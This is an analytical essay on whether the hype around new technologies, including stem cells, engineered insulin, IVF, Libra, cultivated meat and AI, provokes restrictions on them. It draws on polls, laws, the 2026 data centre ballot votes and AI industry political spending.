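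The communication researcher Matthew Nisbet found in *The Competition for Worldviews* (2005) that religious and political values predicted people's views of embryonic stem cell research better than their knowledge of it did. The effect of knowledge also appeared to depend on those values. These findings count against the deficit model and suggest why the promises did little to persuade the most religious voters.

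Nisbet's earlier review of polls shows how much support depended on wording. In the summer of 2001, a poll for ABC News and the website Beliefnet described the possible treatments and found 58% in favour. Another, commissioned by the Catholic bishops, found 24% with a question that mentioned scientists destroying "live embryos" and the use of "your federal tax dollars." Many people evidently had no firm opinion, and each side could get the answer it wanted by mentioning patients or embryos first.

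Some politicians also shifted toward support. In July 2005 Frist, who had called Edwards shameful nine months earlier, broke with Bush and supported funding for newer lines. About fifty House Republicans had already voted for such a bill. It passed the Senate in 2006 by 63 to 37, and the House then fell 51 votes short of overriding Bush's veto. Frist's change of mind fits poorly with the theory that hype creates opponents, because he supported the research even though he despised the promises.

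Voters elsewhere were less supportive than Californians had been. Missouri narrowly protected the research in its constitution in 2006, with 51% of the vote, and New Jersey rejected a plan to borrow $450 million for it the next year. Promotion probably raised support among people with mild doubts but changed few committed opponents' minds. It also tied the research more closely to the Democrats. Ron Reagan told the party's convention that the subject "must not" have anything to do with partisanship, but ended by asking people to "cast a vote for embryonic stem cell research." Federal policy then depended on who was president, though Bush had set his limit three years before that speech.

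### The Hwang fraud

When Ron Reagan described growing stem cells from a patient's own skin, only one team, led by Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University, had reported making a stem cell line from a cloned human embryo. The team announced the result in *Science* in February 2004. The next year Hwang reported eleven more lines, each matched to a patient. South Korea treated him as a national hero, and its post office issued a stamp showing a man rising from a wheelchair.

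Late in 2005 a collaborator stopped working with Hwang Woo-suk over how he had obtained the eggs, and young Korean scientists noticed duplicated images in his paper. In January 2006 a university investigation concluded that he had fabricated the results in both papers and had no cloned lines. His team had used more than 2,000 human eggs, some from junior researchers in his laboratory. The government withdrew his licence for the research, and in 2009 a court convicted him of embezzlement and of breaking the law on buying eggs.

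The fraud wasted years of other scientists' work and confirmed what critics had said about the demand for eggs. Any effect on American opinion or law is harder to find. In Gallup's polls, 60% of Americans considered embryonic stem cell research morally acceptable eight months before the investigation reported, and 61% did four months after. In July, the Senate voted to expand funding. Supporters of the research seem to have blamed Hwang, while opponents already had a stronger reason to object.

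### Clinics and public claims

Clinics profited from the excitement by selling "stem cell" treatments for conditions from baldness to fatal nerve disease, usually with cells from the patient's own fat or bone marrow. In 2016 the researchers Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler counted 570 such clinics in the United States. Few had good evidence that their treatments worked. Caulfield told KQED that exaggerated claims about the science had left the field open to this kind of exploitation. McCormack said he received calls every day from people looking for a trial. One call that day was about a mother with Alzheimer's, a disease for which CIRM had no trials.

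At a Florida clinic in 2015, three women with failing eyesight had cells from their own fat injected into their eyes, and all three lost most or all of their remaining vision. Science 2.0's *US Stem Cell Clinic LLC Guilty Of Selling Adulterated Stem Cell Drug* (2019) reports that the company behind the clinic had adulterated and misbranded its product. The FDA's case against a Californian group took longer. The group won in court in 2022 but lost on appeal in 2024. Foong (2026), in *At last*, reports that the FDA has now obtained a permanent injunction.

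Promotion helped bring about these restrictions by creating customers for the clinics. But the main legal question was whether fat cells become a drug once a clinic has processed them, and the injuries mattered at least as much as the claims. Enthusiasm for the cells has not always led to stricter rules, either. In 2025 Florida passed a law allowing doctors to offer some stem cell treatments that the FDA has not approved.

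Researchers worried that patients would blame the whole field for the clinics. In May 2016 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) added advice on public claims to its guidelines. The society asks scientists to be accurate and balanced, to describe risks and uncertainties as well as benefits, and to correct misleading accounts of their work. It also asks them to be cautious when predicting when a treatment will arrive, whether regulators will approve it, or what it will do for the economy. The campaign for Proposition 71 had made confident predictions about both arrival dates and economic effects. But the guidelines are voluntary, so clinics and politicians can ignore them. Caulfield also doubted that they could do much to counter the rewards for exaggeration, which affect universities, journals, funders and reporters.

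### The pause of 2026

On January 23, 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines and asked the public whether researchers still needed the cells (NIH, 2026). Since 2007, scientists have been able to turn human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, without using an embryo. NIH presented embryonic cells as a technology that better ones were replacing. It said that scientists were submitting fewer new lines and that it had last approved one in December 2023.

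The ISSCR replied that embryonic cells were still the standard against which scientists judged the alternatives, and that a pause could disrupt clinical research. It also argued that further limits would not save any embryos, since the 1996 amendment already bars federal funding for extracting the cells. Opponents can answer that a grant for work on new lines gives someone else a reason to make them. Bush chose a cut-off date in 2001 to avoid creating that incentive.

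Disappointment that treatments made from embryonic cells were still in trials may have made the pause easier to defend. But neither NIH's announcement nor the main argument of the pause's supporters relied on the promises of 2004. Four Catholic organisations, including the National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026), responded by restating their commitment to human dignity. Grassley (2026) published a letter asking NIH to stop accepting new lines permanently and to close its registry of approved ones.

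NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since the consultation closed on April 24. That day, 23 members of Congress asked the agency to end its use of embryonic stem cells, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026). One of the two lead signatories, Roger Wicker, now a senator, had helped write the 1996 ban.

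## Technologies promoted with other results

The histories of nuclear power, cryonics, GM food and stem cells all include a restriction, so studying only them would mean choosing cases by their outcome. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, and human insulin made by bacteria both made headlines in the summer of 1978. Their promoters made large claims, and both are now ordinary medicine. By contrast, Facebook never launched Libra, the currency it announced in 2019, and several governments have banned meat grown from animal cells before most people could try it.

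### Insulin from bacteria

People with diabetes used to inject insulin taken from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. It took about 8,000 pounds of glands to make one pound of insulin, and some forecasters feared a shortage. In September 1978 Genentech, a young Californian company, announced that it and the City of Hope hospital had made human insulin in bacteria. They used recombinant DNA, a method that had frightened people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, two years earlier.

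Companies promoted genetically engineered medicines at least as loudly as Monsanto later promoted its products. When Genentech sold shares to the public in 1980, before it had a product on the market, the price went from $35 to $88 within an hour. That year *Time* put interferon, a protein that companies hoped to make by genetic engineering, on its cover as a possible cancer drug. Interferon turned out to help with a few cancers but was not a general cure. Investors lost money and patients were disappointed, but nobody used the failure to demand a ban on engineered medicines.

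Earle Harbison of Monsanto told Eichenwald and colleagues that the company's managers had expected "fanfare" for lifesaving drugs and scepticism about "monkeying around with plants and food." Virginia Walbot, a Stanford biologist, told the same reporters that Edison had won people over by lighting a night-time baseball game, and asked what would have happened if he had shown them the electric chair first. Victor points out in *Across the Rubicon* that consumers accepted synthetic insulin but opposed engineered crops, which brought them no visible benefit.

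For most patients, though, the new insulin worked about as well as purified pork insulin. Its main advantages were a secure supply and fewer allergic reactions. Patients could see that it treated their diabetes and was injected like the insulin they already took.

Human insulin was also regulated under a system that people already knew. The FDA required trials of every new drug, and it approved human insulin in October 1982 after a five-month review. It needed no new rules, and nobody proposed waiving the existing ones, as the government did for GM food ten years later. Patients could also choose animal insulin, which stayed on sale in the United States for more than two decades. Some people, especially in Britain, complained that human insulin gave them less warning of low blood sugar. They campaigned to keep animal insulin available but did not ask governments to ban human insulin.

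Engineered insulin did meet opposition in Germany, where the chemical company Hoechst built a plant near Frankfurt to make it with bacteria. Local residents and the Green Party fought the plant, and in 1989 a court in Hesse stopped the project because no German law yet covered such factories. Parliament passed one the next year, but Hoechst did not begin production until 1998. Germans with diabetes could use imported engineered insulin throughout. The people who fought the plant would have lived beside it, and most of them did not need insulin.

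### In vitro fertilisation

IVF met much more hostility. In 1969 the physiologist Robert Edwards and his colleagues, including the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe, reported fertilising human eggs in a dish. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted political and moral uproar. The ethicist Leon Kass argued in 1971 that doctors would be experimenting on a child who could not consent and might be born damaged.

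That year Britain's Medical Research Council refused Edwards and Steptoe a grant. Martin Johnson and colleagues, who later studied the council's files, found that its referees wanted safety studies in primates first and doubted that infertility mattered much when governments were worried about overpopulation. The referees also disliked how often the two men talked to the press. Edwards and Steptoe seem to have offended them much as cryonicists offended cryobiologists. This set them back, but they found private money and carried on.

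In 1973 a department head at Columbia University in New York ended an attempt at IVF by removing the couple's eggs from the incubator, and the couple sued. The next year the British gynaecologist Douglas Bevis told a medical meeting that three babies conceived by IVF had already been born. He gave no evidence, and colleagues and reporters attacked him.

Louise Brown was born, apparently healthy, in Oldham, England, on July 25, 1978. A few weeks later a jury awarded the New York couple $50,000.

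American opinion of IVF seems to have changed before Louise Brown's birth or very soon after it. In a 1969 Harris poll, most people thought conceiving babies this way was against God's will. In 1978 Gallup found about 60% in favour, and just over half said they would use IVF if they could not have children otherwise. The pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the change can't be calculated from these results. In 2024, 82% of Americans told Gallup IVF was morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same about destroying the spare embryos it often produces.

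Rules came later and varied. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first law specifically on IVF in 1984, six years before Britain's. In 1992 the US Congress required clinics to report their success rates, partly in response to exaggerated advertising. Some countries went much further. Costa Rica's constitutional court banned IVF in 2000, and the ban lasted until an international court ruled against it in 2012. Italy prohibited the use of donated eggs and sperm in 2004 and limited doctors to three embryos at a time, until its own courts struck down those limits.

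The United States also restricted federal funding for IVF research but left the treatment itself available. A 1975 rule required an ethics board to review such research before the government could fund it. The board's term ended in 1980 and nobody appointed another, so the rule blocked funding until Congress removed it in 1993. Meanwhile, American clinics treated paying patients with little federal supervision. Opponents of embryo research could not stop couples from getting IVF, even though they could keep public money out of the research.

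### Libra

Facebook published its plan for Libra in a white paper on June 18, 2019. It promised "a simple global currency and financial infrastructure that empowers billions of people," including the 1.7 billion adults without a bank account. An association in Geneva, with 28 founding members that included Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, would issue the coins and back them with bank deposits and government debt in several currencies. The association hoped to launch Libra in the first half of 2020.

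| 2019 | Response |
|---|---|
| June 18 | Maxine Waters, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, asks Facebook to stop work. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, says Libra must not become a sovereign currency |
| July 2 | Waters and other House Democrats ask in writing for an immediate moratorium |
| July 10 | Jerome Powell, chairman of the Federal Reserve, tells Congress that Libra raises serious concerns |
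| July 15 | Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury secretary, calls it a national security issue |
| July 16–17 | Both houses of Congress hold hearings |

Libra's restriction followed its promotion faster than any other in these histories, and officials stated their concerns plainly. Waters cited Facebook's "troubled past." The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users, and regulators were about to fine Facebook $5 billion over privacy. House Democrats warned in their letter that Libra might rival the dollar and American monetary policy. Powell's concerns were privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability.

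Two of these worries were about who was proposing the plan and how large it was, and Facebook had itself advertised the size. Other companies already issued coins tied to the dollar. One of these coins, Tether, had several billion dollars' worth in circulation and a doubtful reputation, yet it had never provoked a reaction like this. Tether was a coin for speculators and did not threaten central banks in the way a currency for billions of people might.

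In September Le Maire said that France could not authorise Libra on European soil. In October two senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe that regulators would examine their other business more closely if they stayed in the project. All three left within days, and PayPal had already left.

In April 2020 the association scaled back its plan, proposing mainly coins that would each be tied to one national currency. It changed its name to Diem that December, and later moved from Switzerland to the United States and found a partner bank, Silvergate. But in January 2022 it sold its technology to Silvergate for about $180 million, and its chief executive said that talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

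If the first announcement had been the whole problem, the more modest version should have done better. Perhaps officials still remembered the original ambition, but it seems at least as likely that they objected to any currency run by a company with more than two billion users. Facebook could not have hidden its size by writing a less ambitious white paper. David Marcus, who led the project at Facebook, later called its end a political killing, though he has an obvious interest in that account.

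No law banned Libra by name. In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which licenses dollar coins broadly like those Diem wanted to issue, but bars large public companies outside finance from issuing them unless a committee of senior officials agrees unanimously.

### Meat without livestock

Cultivated meat is made from animal cells grown in tanks. In 2013 the Dutch scientist Mark Post served reporters in London the first cultivated burger, which cost about €250,000. In 2016 Uma Valeti, head of the Californian start-up Memphis Meats, said the company planned to do to the meat industry what the car had done to the horse and buggy, and that raising animals for food would become unthinkable. Bill Gates, an investor in Memphis Meats, said in 2021 that all rich countries should move entirely to synthetic beef, in which he included plant-based products.

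Valeti's company, now called Upside Foods, describes itself more gently. Its lawyers at the Institute for Justice say he aimed to provide "an alternative to conventional meat."

American regulators approved cultivated chicken from Upside and one other company in June 2023, and two expensive restaurants briefly served it (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026, nobody in the country was producing cultivated meat for sale, according to CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026). Bans have spread much faster than the product, and *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, by Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, lists eight states that have banned it.

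| Place | Ban passed | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2023 | No end date, but its legal force is disputed |
| Florida, Alabama | 2024 | No end date |
| Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska | 2025 | No end date |
| Indiana | 2025 | June 2027 |
| Texas | 2025 | September 2027 |
| South Dakota | 2026 | June 2031 |

Louisiana has also passed a ban, which will take effect only if the US Supreme Court rules that such laws are constitutional.

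The first article of Italy's law bases the ban on human health, the interests of citizens, the country's food heritage and the precautionary principle (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni in materia di divieto di produzione e di immissione sul mercato*, 2023). Fines run from €10,000 to as much as €150,000, and anyone who finances or promotes the forbidden activity can face the same penalties. The agriculture minister, Francesco Lollobrigida, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that multinationals had hoped for "monstrous profits" at the expense of Italians' jobs and health. Coldiretti, the country's largest farmers' association, was among the first to call for the ban, according to Trade Magazin's *The production and trade of artificial meat was banned*.

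No company could have sold cultivated meat in Italy anyway, because the EU had not authorised any. Italy also broke an EU procedure by passing the law before the European Commission and other member states could comment. Lollobrigida claimed that the Commission had accepted the law as compatible with the single market, but a Commission spokeswoman said this was untrue (Eunews (2024)). An Italian start-up, Bruno Cell, argues that the ban therefore currently has no legal effect.

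When Florida Governor Ron DeSantis signed the ban on cultivated meat, he said, "We will save our beef." Reason's *A Federal Judge Greenlights a Lawsuit* also quotes the state's agriculture commissioner, Wilton Simpson, who called cultivated meat "a disgraceful attempt to undermine our proud traditions and prosperity." Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy* reports that DeSantis said he was fighting a plan by "the global elite" to force the world to eat meat from a petri dish, or bugs. Collins, another Florida supporter of the ban, told The Christian Science Monitor that safety was his main reason and agriculture came second. Leaders of the cattlemen's associations stood beside the governors of Florida and Alabama as they signed.

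These statements are fairly good evidence that promotion contributed. Years before the bans, promoters had said they wanted livestock farming to end. DeSantis presented that hope as a threat, although nobody in the industry had proposed forcing anyone to eat anything. Ranchers would still have had a reason to object if the companies had only ever promised an alternative, because plant-based drinks had grown from about 6% to 15% of American milk sales in a decade, according to figures in the same article.

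Lawmakers may now become less candid about their reasons. Upside is suing Florida partly under a constitutional doctrine that stops states from protecting local businesses from out-of-state competitors, and its complaint cites remarks by DeSantis and Simpson as evidence. Officials who want to keep the ban therefore have good reason to talk about safety instead of protecting local businesses. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that federal poultry law does not override the ban, which it compared to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat (Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026)). The ruling did not settle the protectionism claim. In Texas, a judge let a similar claim proceed in January 2026 but left that state's ban in force in the meantime.

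Farmers were divided over the bans on lab-grown meat. *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading, but Some Ranchers Are Speaking Out* (Scott-Reid, 2025) reports that some ranchers opposed them. South Dakota's governor vetoed a permanent ban and accepted the five-year one.

### What separated the accepted from the restricted

| | Engineered insulin | IVF | Libra | Cultivated meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was benefiting when opponents tried to stop it? | People with diabetes | Nobody before 1978, then infertile couples | Nobody | Almost nobody |
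| Who felt threatened? | Neighbours of one factory | People who believed it wronged embryos or children | Central banks and finance ministries | Livestock farmers |
| Could people decline it? | Yes | Yes | Individuals could, but a country might not escape its effects | Yes |
| Did a trusted regulator exist? | Yes | Not for IVF itself | Several, and they objected | Yes, but states overrode it |

All four technologies had loud promoters, so loud promotion does not explain their different results, and consumer choice does not explain them either. Lack of choice did much to turn Europeans against GM food, but eight states banned cultivated chicken even though anyone could refuse it. Labels do not help ranchers, because they worry about the shoppers who will buy the product.

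A trusted regulator probably helped insulin, but IVF spread for years without a dedicated regulator, and federal approval did not protect cultivated meat from bans. Approval may even have brought the bans sooner by making sales possible.

The answers to the other two questions fit the results better. Insulin and IVF soon had patients who would have fought to keep them, and neither threatened a powerful industry or a government's authority. Libra and cultivated meat had hardly any users and very well-organised opponents. Alabama offers an unusually close comparison. In February 2024 its supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under a state wrongful-death law, and several clinics stopped IVF treatment. Patients protested, and within three weeks the legislature, most of whose members opposed abortion, had given the clinics legal protection. Two months later the same legislature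 banned cultivated meat, which many cattlemen opposed and no patients depended on.

These two conditions occurred together, so the four cases cannot show which mattered more. Uber's history suggests that demand from users can sometimes outweigh opposition from a threatened trade. Taxi drivers were organised and had valuable licences to protect, but many cities that first called the service illegal later wrote rules to allow it, partly because so many people were already using it.

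The content of the promotion may matter as well. Genentech and Steptoe mostly described what a patient would get. Facebook and Memphis Meats also announced what they would replace, and the people who ran or owned it heard them. Such a claim can cause trouble even if it is true, so it is a different fault from overpromising. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the technology itself, since a cheap substitute for beef would threaten ranchers however a company described it.

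Four cases prove very little. AI Impacts notes that most technologies are never banned, so there were hundreds of other possible comparisons, and a different four might have led to another conclusion. A factor can also match the outcomes by chance. Suppose a factor is unrelated to acceptance but present in two of the four cases. The chance that those two are the accepted ones is one in six. Someone who tries four such factors has about a 52% chance of finding at least one that matches perfectly.

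## AI developers: promotion, public opinion and new restrictions

AI companies have gone further than Facebook or Memphis Meats did and said that their products may replace most human work. In November 2026 American voters chose to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, in nearly every place that put the question on a ballot. The companies' claims explain the worry about jobs better than they explain those votes. Opponents mostly complain about electricity, pollution and land, and cities were halting data centres before most people had heard of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

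### What the companies said

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines the company's goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." With good reason, investors may read this as an offer of a share in most of the world's wages, and the people who earn those wages as a threat.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the leading companies needed far more money for computers and had a much larger audience.

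| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| September 2024 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, in *The Intelligence Age* | Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive in "a few thousand days" |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* | AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten |
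| January 2025 | OpenAI, announcing its Stargate project | $500 billion of data centres will create hundreds of thousands of American jobs |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, advising the White House | America's lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing" |
| May 2025 | Amodei, to the news site Axios | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years |
| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | Superintelligence is "now in sight" |

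Amodei described to Axios a possible future in which doctors have cured cancer and the economy grows by 10% a year, but "20% of people don't have jobs." Smaller companies have been cruder. In late 2024 Artisan, a start-up that sells software for sales teams, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans." They were aimed at managers but visible to anyone walking past. Artisan's chief executive told a reporter that "you don't draw eyes with boring messaging."

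In his 2024 essay, Amodei warned that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits, and wrote that he disliked hearing their leaders speak like prophets. Later in the same essay, he predicted that AI might help to double the human lifespan.

The companies used the race with China mainly to argue against regulation. In the same advice to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws. This argument seems to have had limited appeal. Pew Research Center reports that most Americans think China is ahead in AI, but only 43% consider American leadership extremely or very important.

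The claims have since become more urgent. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Clark used to think this would probably become possible in 2028, but now thinks 2027 is more likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said a friend at Anthropic expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. Patel thought a company that really believed this should publish its evidence.

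### Opinion since 2021

Americans' opinion of AI worsened most in the months after ChatGPT appeared. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the share of adults who told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
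| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Pew carried out the 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release and the next in summer 2023. Between the two, people tried the product, read about students cheating with it, and heard the heads of the leading companies compare its dangers to nuclear war. The polls cannot separate the effects of these events. The overall figure has hardly moved since the 2023 survey, although all but the first of the companies' claims listed above came later. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so a change from 50% to 52% means little.

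Overall concern held steady between 2023 and 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. If the companies' promises turned the country against AI, the drop in the older group needs explaining, since that group heard the same promises.

*The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a larger change in a poll by Gallup and Bentley University, in which the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Gallup had found 40% in 2023, so opinion had improved and then returned to about where it started. The share who call themselves knowledgeable about AI also rose, and Wilkins concludes that people like AI less as they learn more about it. This is weak support for that conclusion, because the people who began calling themselves knowledgeable may not be the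 same people who came to think AI does more harm than good.

Public demand for rules on AI is broad. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly. Those who said too quickly included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. On the question of which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither.

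In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator polls for progressive groups, but 61% of the Republicans it asked agreed. It also found that people had begun to treat AI as a political issue. The share who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October.

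This resembles attitude activation. The share of people who were worried had changed little for three years, and then many more of them wanted Congress to act. But nobody has shown that a message from the companies or anyone else caused that increase.

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters depended on the question asked. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI regulation. Half said AI was moving too fast, but they ranked it last of 13 issues. Seven weeks later, in an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The campaign may have changed some minds, but the 56% probably overstates AI's importance, because ranking 13 issues is a stricter test of what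 matters to voters than answering a question about one.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was about 50% in the United States and Italy, but lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, including South Korea, where it was 16%. A 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman found that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans, though Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise something their government promotes. South Koreans can read Altman's essays as easily as Americans can, so developers' claims do not alone explain the difference, but Americans hear more of them and live near more data centres.

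### Laws on AI models

Some of the best-known AI law is too old to be a backlash against today's AI companies. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models, partly because of ChatGPT's success, and the law entered into force in August 2024. In spring 2023, Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks because of how OpenAI handled personal data.

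American states passed mostly modest AI laws after ChatGPT appeared. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on AI used for decisions such as hiring, then postponed it. California's governor vetoed a stronger safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and a year later signed a milder one, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. None of these laws stops a company from building or selling a model. Illinois went further in a narrow area when it banned AI therapy in August 2025.

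Supporters of these laws cited the companies' own words. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, argued that it only required developers to carry out the safety testing they had repeatedly promised. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centres. In a Guardian article that month he quoted Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, on the jobs that AI would replace. These quotations are direct evidence that promotion contributed to his call for a moratorium. But Sanders had been campaigning against billionaires for decades, and he would probably have found other reasons to oppose them.

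The industry's allies in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By October 2026, Hashim and Irwin considered it politically untenable to override state laws without a federal standard to replace them. That month eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors.

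### Votes on data centres

Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that the November 3 measures were spread over ten states, with 21 in Ohio. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists outright bans, limits on the electricity a site may use, zoning votes and advisory questions among them. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported it. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. The only vote that data centres did not lose was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

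These were small elections. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, count about 266,000 votes on 47 measures, with 77% in favour of restrictions. The average measure drew fewer than 6,000 votes, while more than 100 million Americans vote in midterm elections. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results are another case of selection on the outcome. But national polls also found strong opposition. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. By comparison, 53% of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that they opposed a nuclear plant in their area.

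Larger restrictions may follow. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The governor she defeated, Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt permits. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned US data centre capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres.

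Opponents of data centers give mostly local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. Slade and colleagues, who write for a group that campaigns against large technology companies, cite a Gallup poll in which 72% gave environmental or quality-of-life reasons. Companies would have faced all of these complaints even if they had never mentioned superintelligence.

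Earlier restrictions on data centres support this. Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres for a year in 2019, and Singapore did so from 2019 to 2022. Ireland's grid operator has largely refused to connect new ones around Dublin since about 2021. All three acted before ChatGPT existed, because of demands on power or land. Data centres at the time mostly stored files and ran websites, and were not promoted as a way to cure cancer.

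Promotion may still have contributed in two ways. First, if investors had not believed what companies said about AI, there would have been fewer data centres to vote on. Second, the promises may have made some voters fear AI, and a vote on a data centre may be the only vote on AI that most people ever get. A resident of Piqua who worries that superintelligence will harm a child's career can vote against the people who invited Meta. The exit poll covered AI and data centres together, so it does not show how many voters thought this way.

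Promises of local jobs may also have disappointed people. OpenAI promised hundreds of thousands of jobs, which sounded like long-term factory work, but most data centre jobs are in construction and end once the centre is built.

### Advertising and political spending

Companies have answered the opposition partly with advertising. In late 2025 Meta spent about $6 million on television advertisements that credited one of its data centres with reviving the town of Altoona, Iowa. Wilkins cites a Politico survey in which opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 41% in July. As with Monsanto's British campaign, this rise does not show that the advertisements increased opposition, because other reasons for opposition were growing at the same time.

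In September 2025 a start-up called Friend spent about $1 million on posters in the New York subway advertising a necklace containing an AI companion. Passengers covered the posters with angry messages about surveillance and loneliness. The founder said he had left white space on them so that people would write on them. The campaign brought him publicity, but photographs of the messages insulting AI were widely shared, which was bad publicity for other AI companies.

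The industry spent much more on elections. AI super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give to candidates, put $79 million into 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another leading donor. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

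| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| South Carolina, Senate | Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |

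In New York, Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group's advertisements there did little to promote AI. They attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, so the result is poor evidence of how voters respond to promises about the technology.

In South Carolina the money became an issue. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline." Before the election, Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, reported that rich donors in the industry were withholding support because it might hurt a candidate more than it helped. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found the super PACs changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the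 AI Kill Switch Act. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

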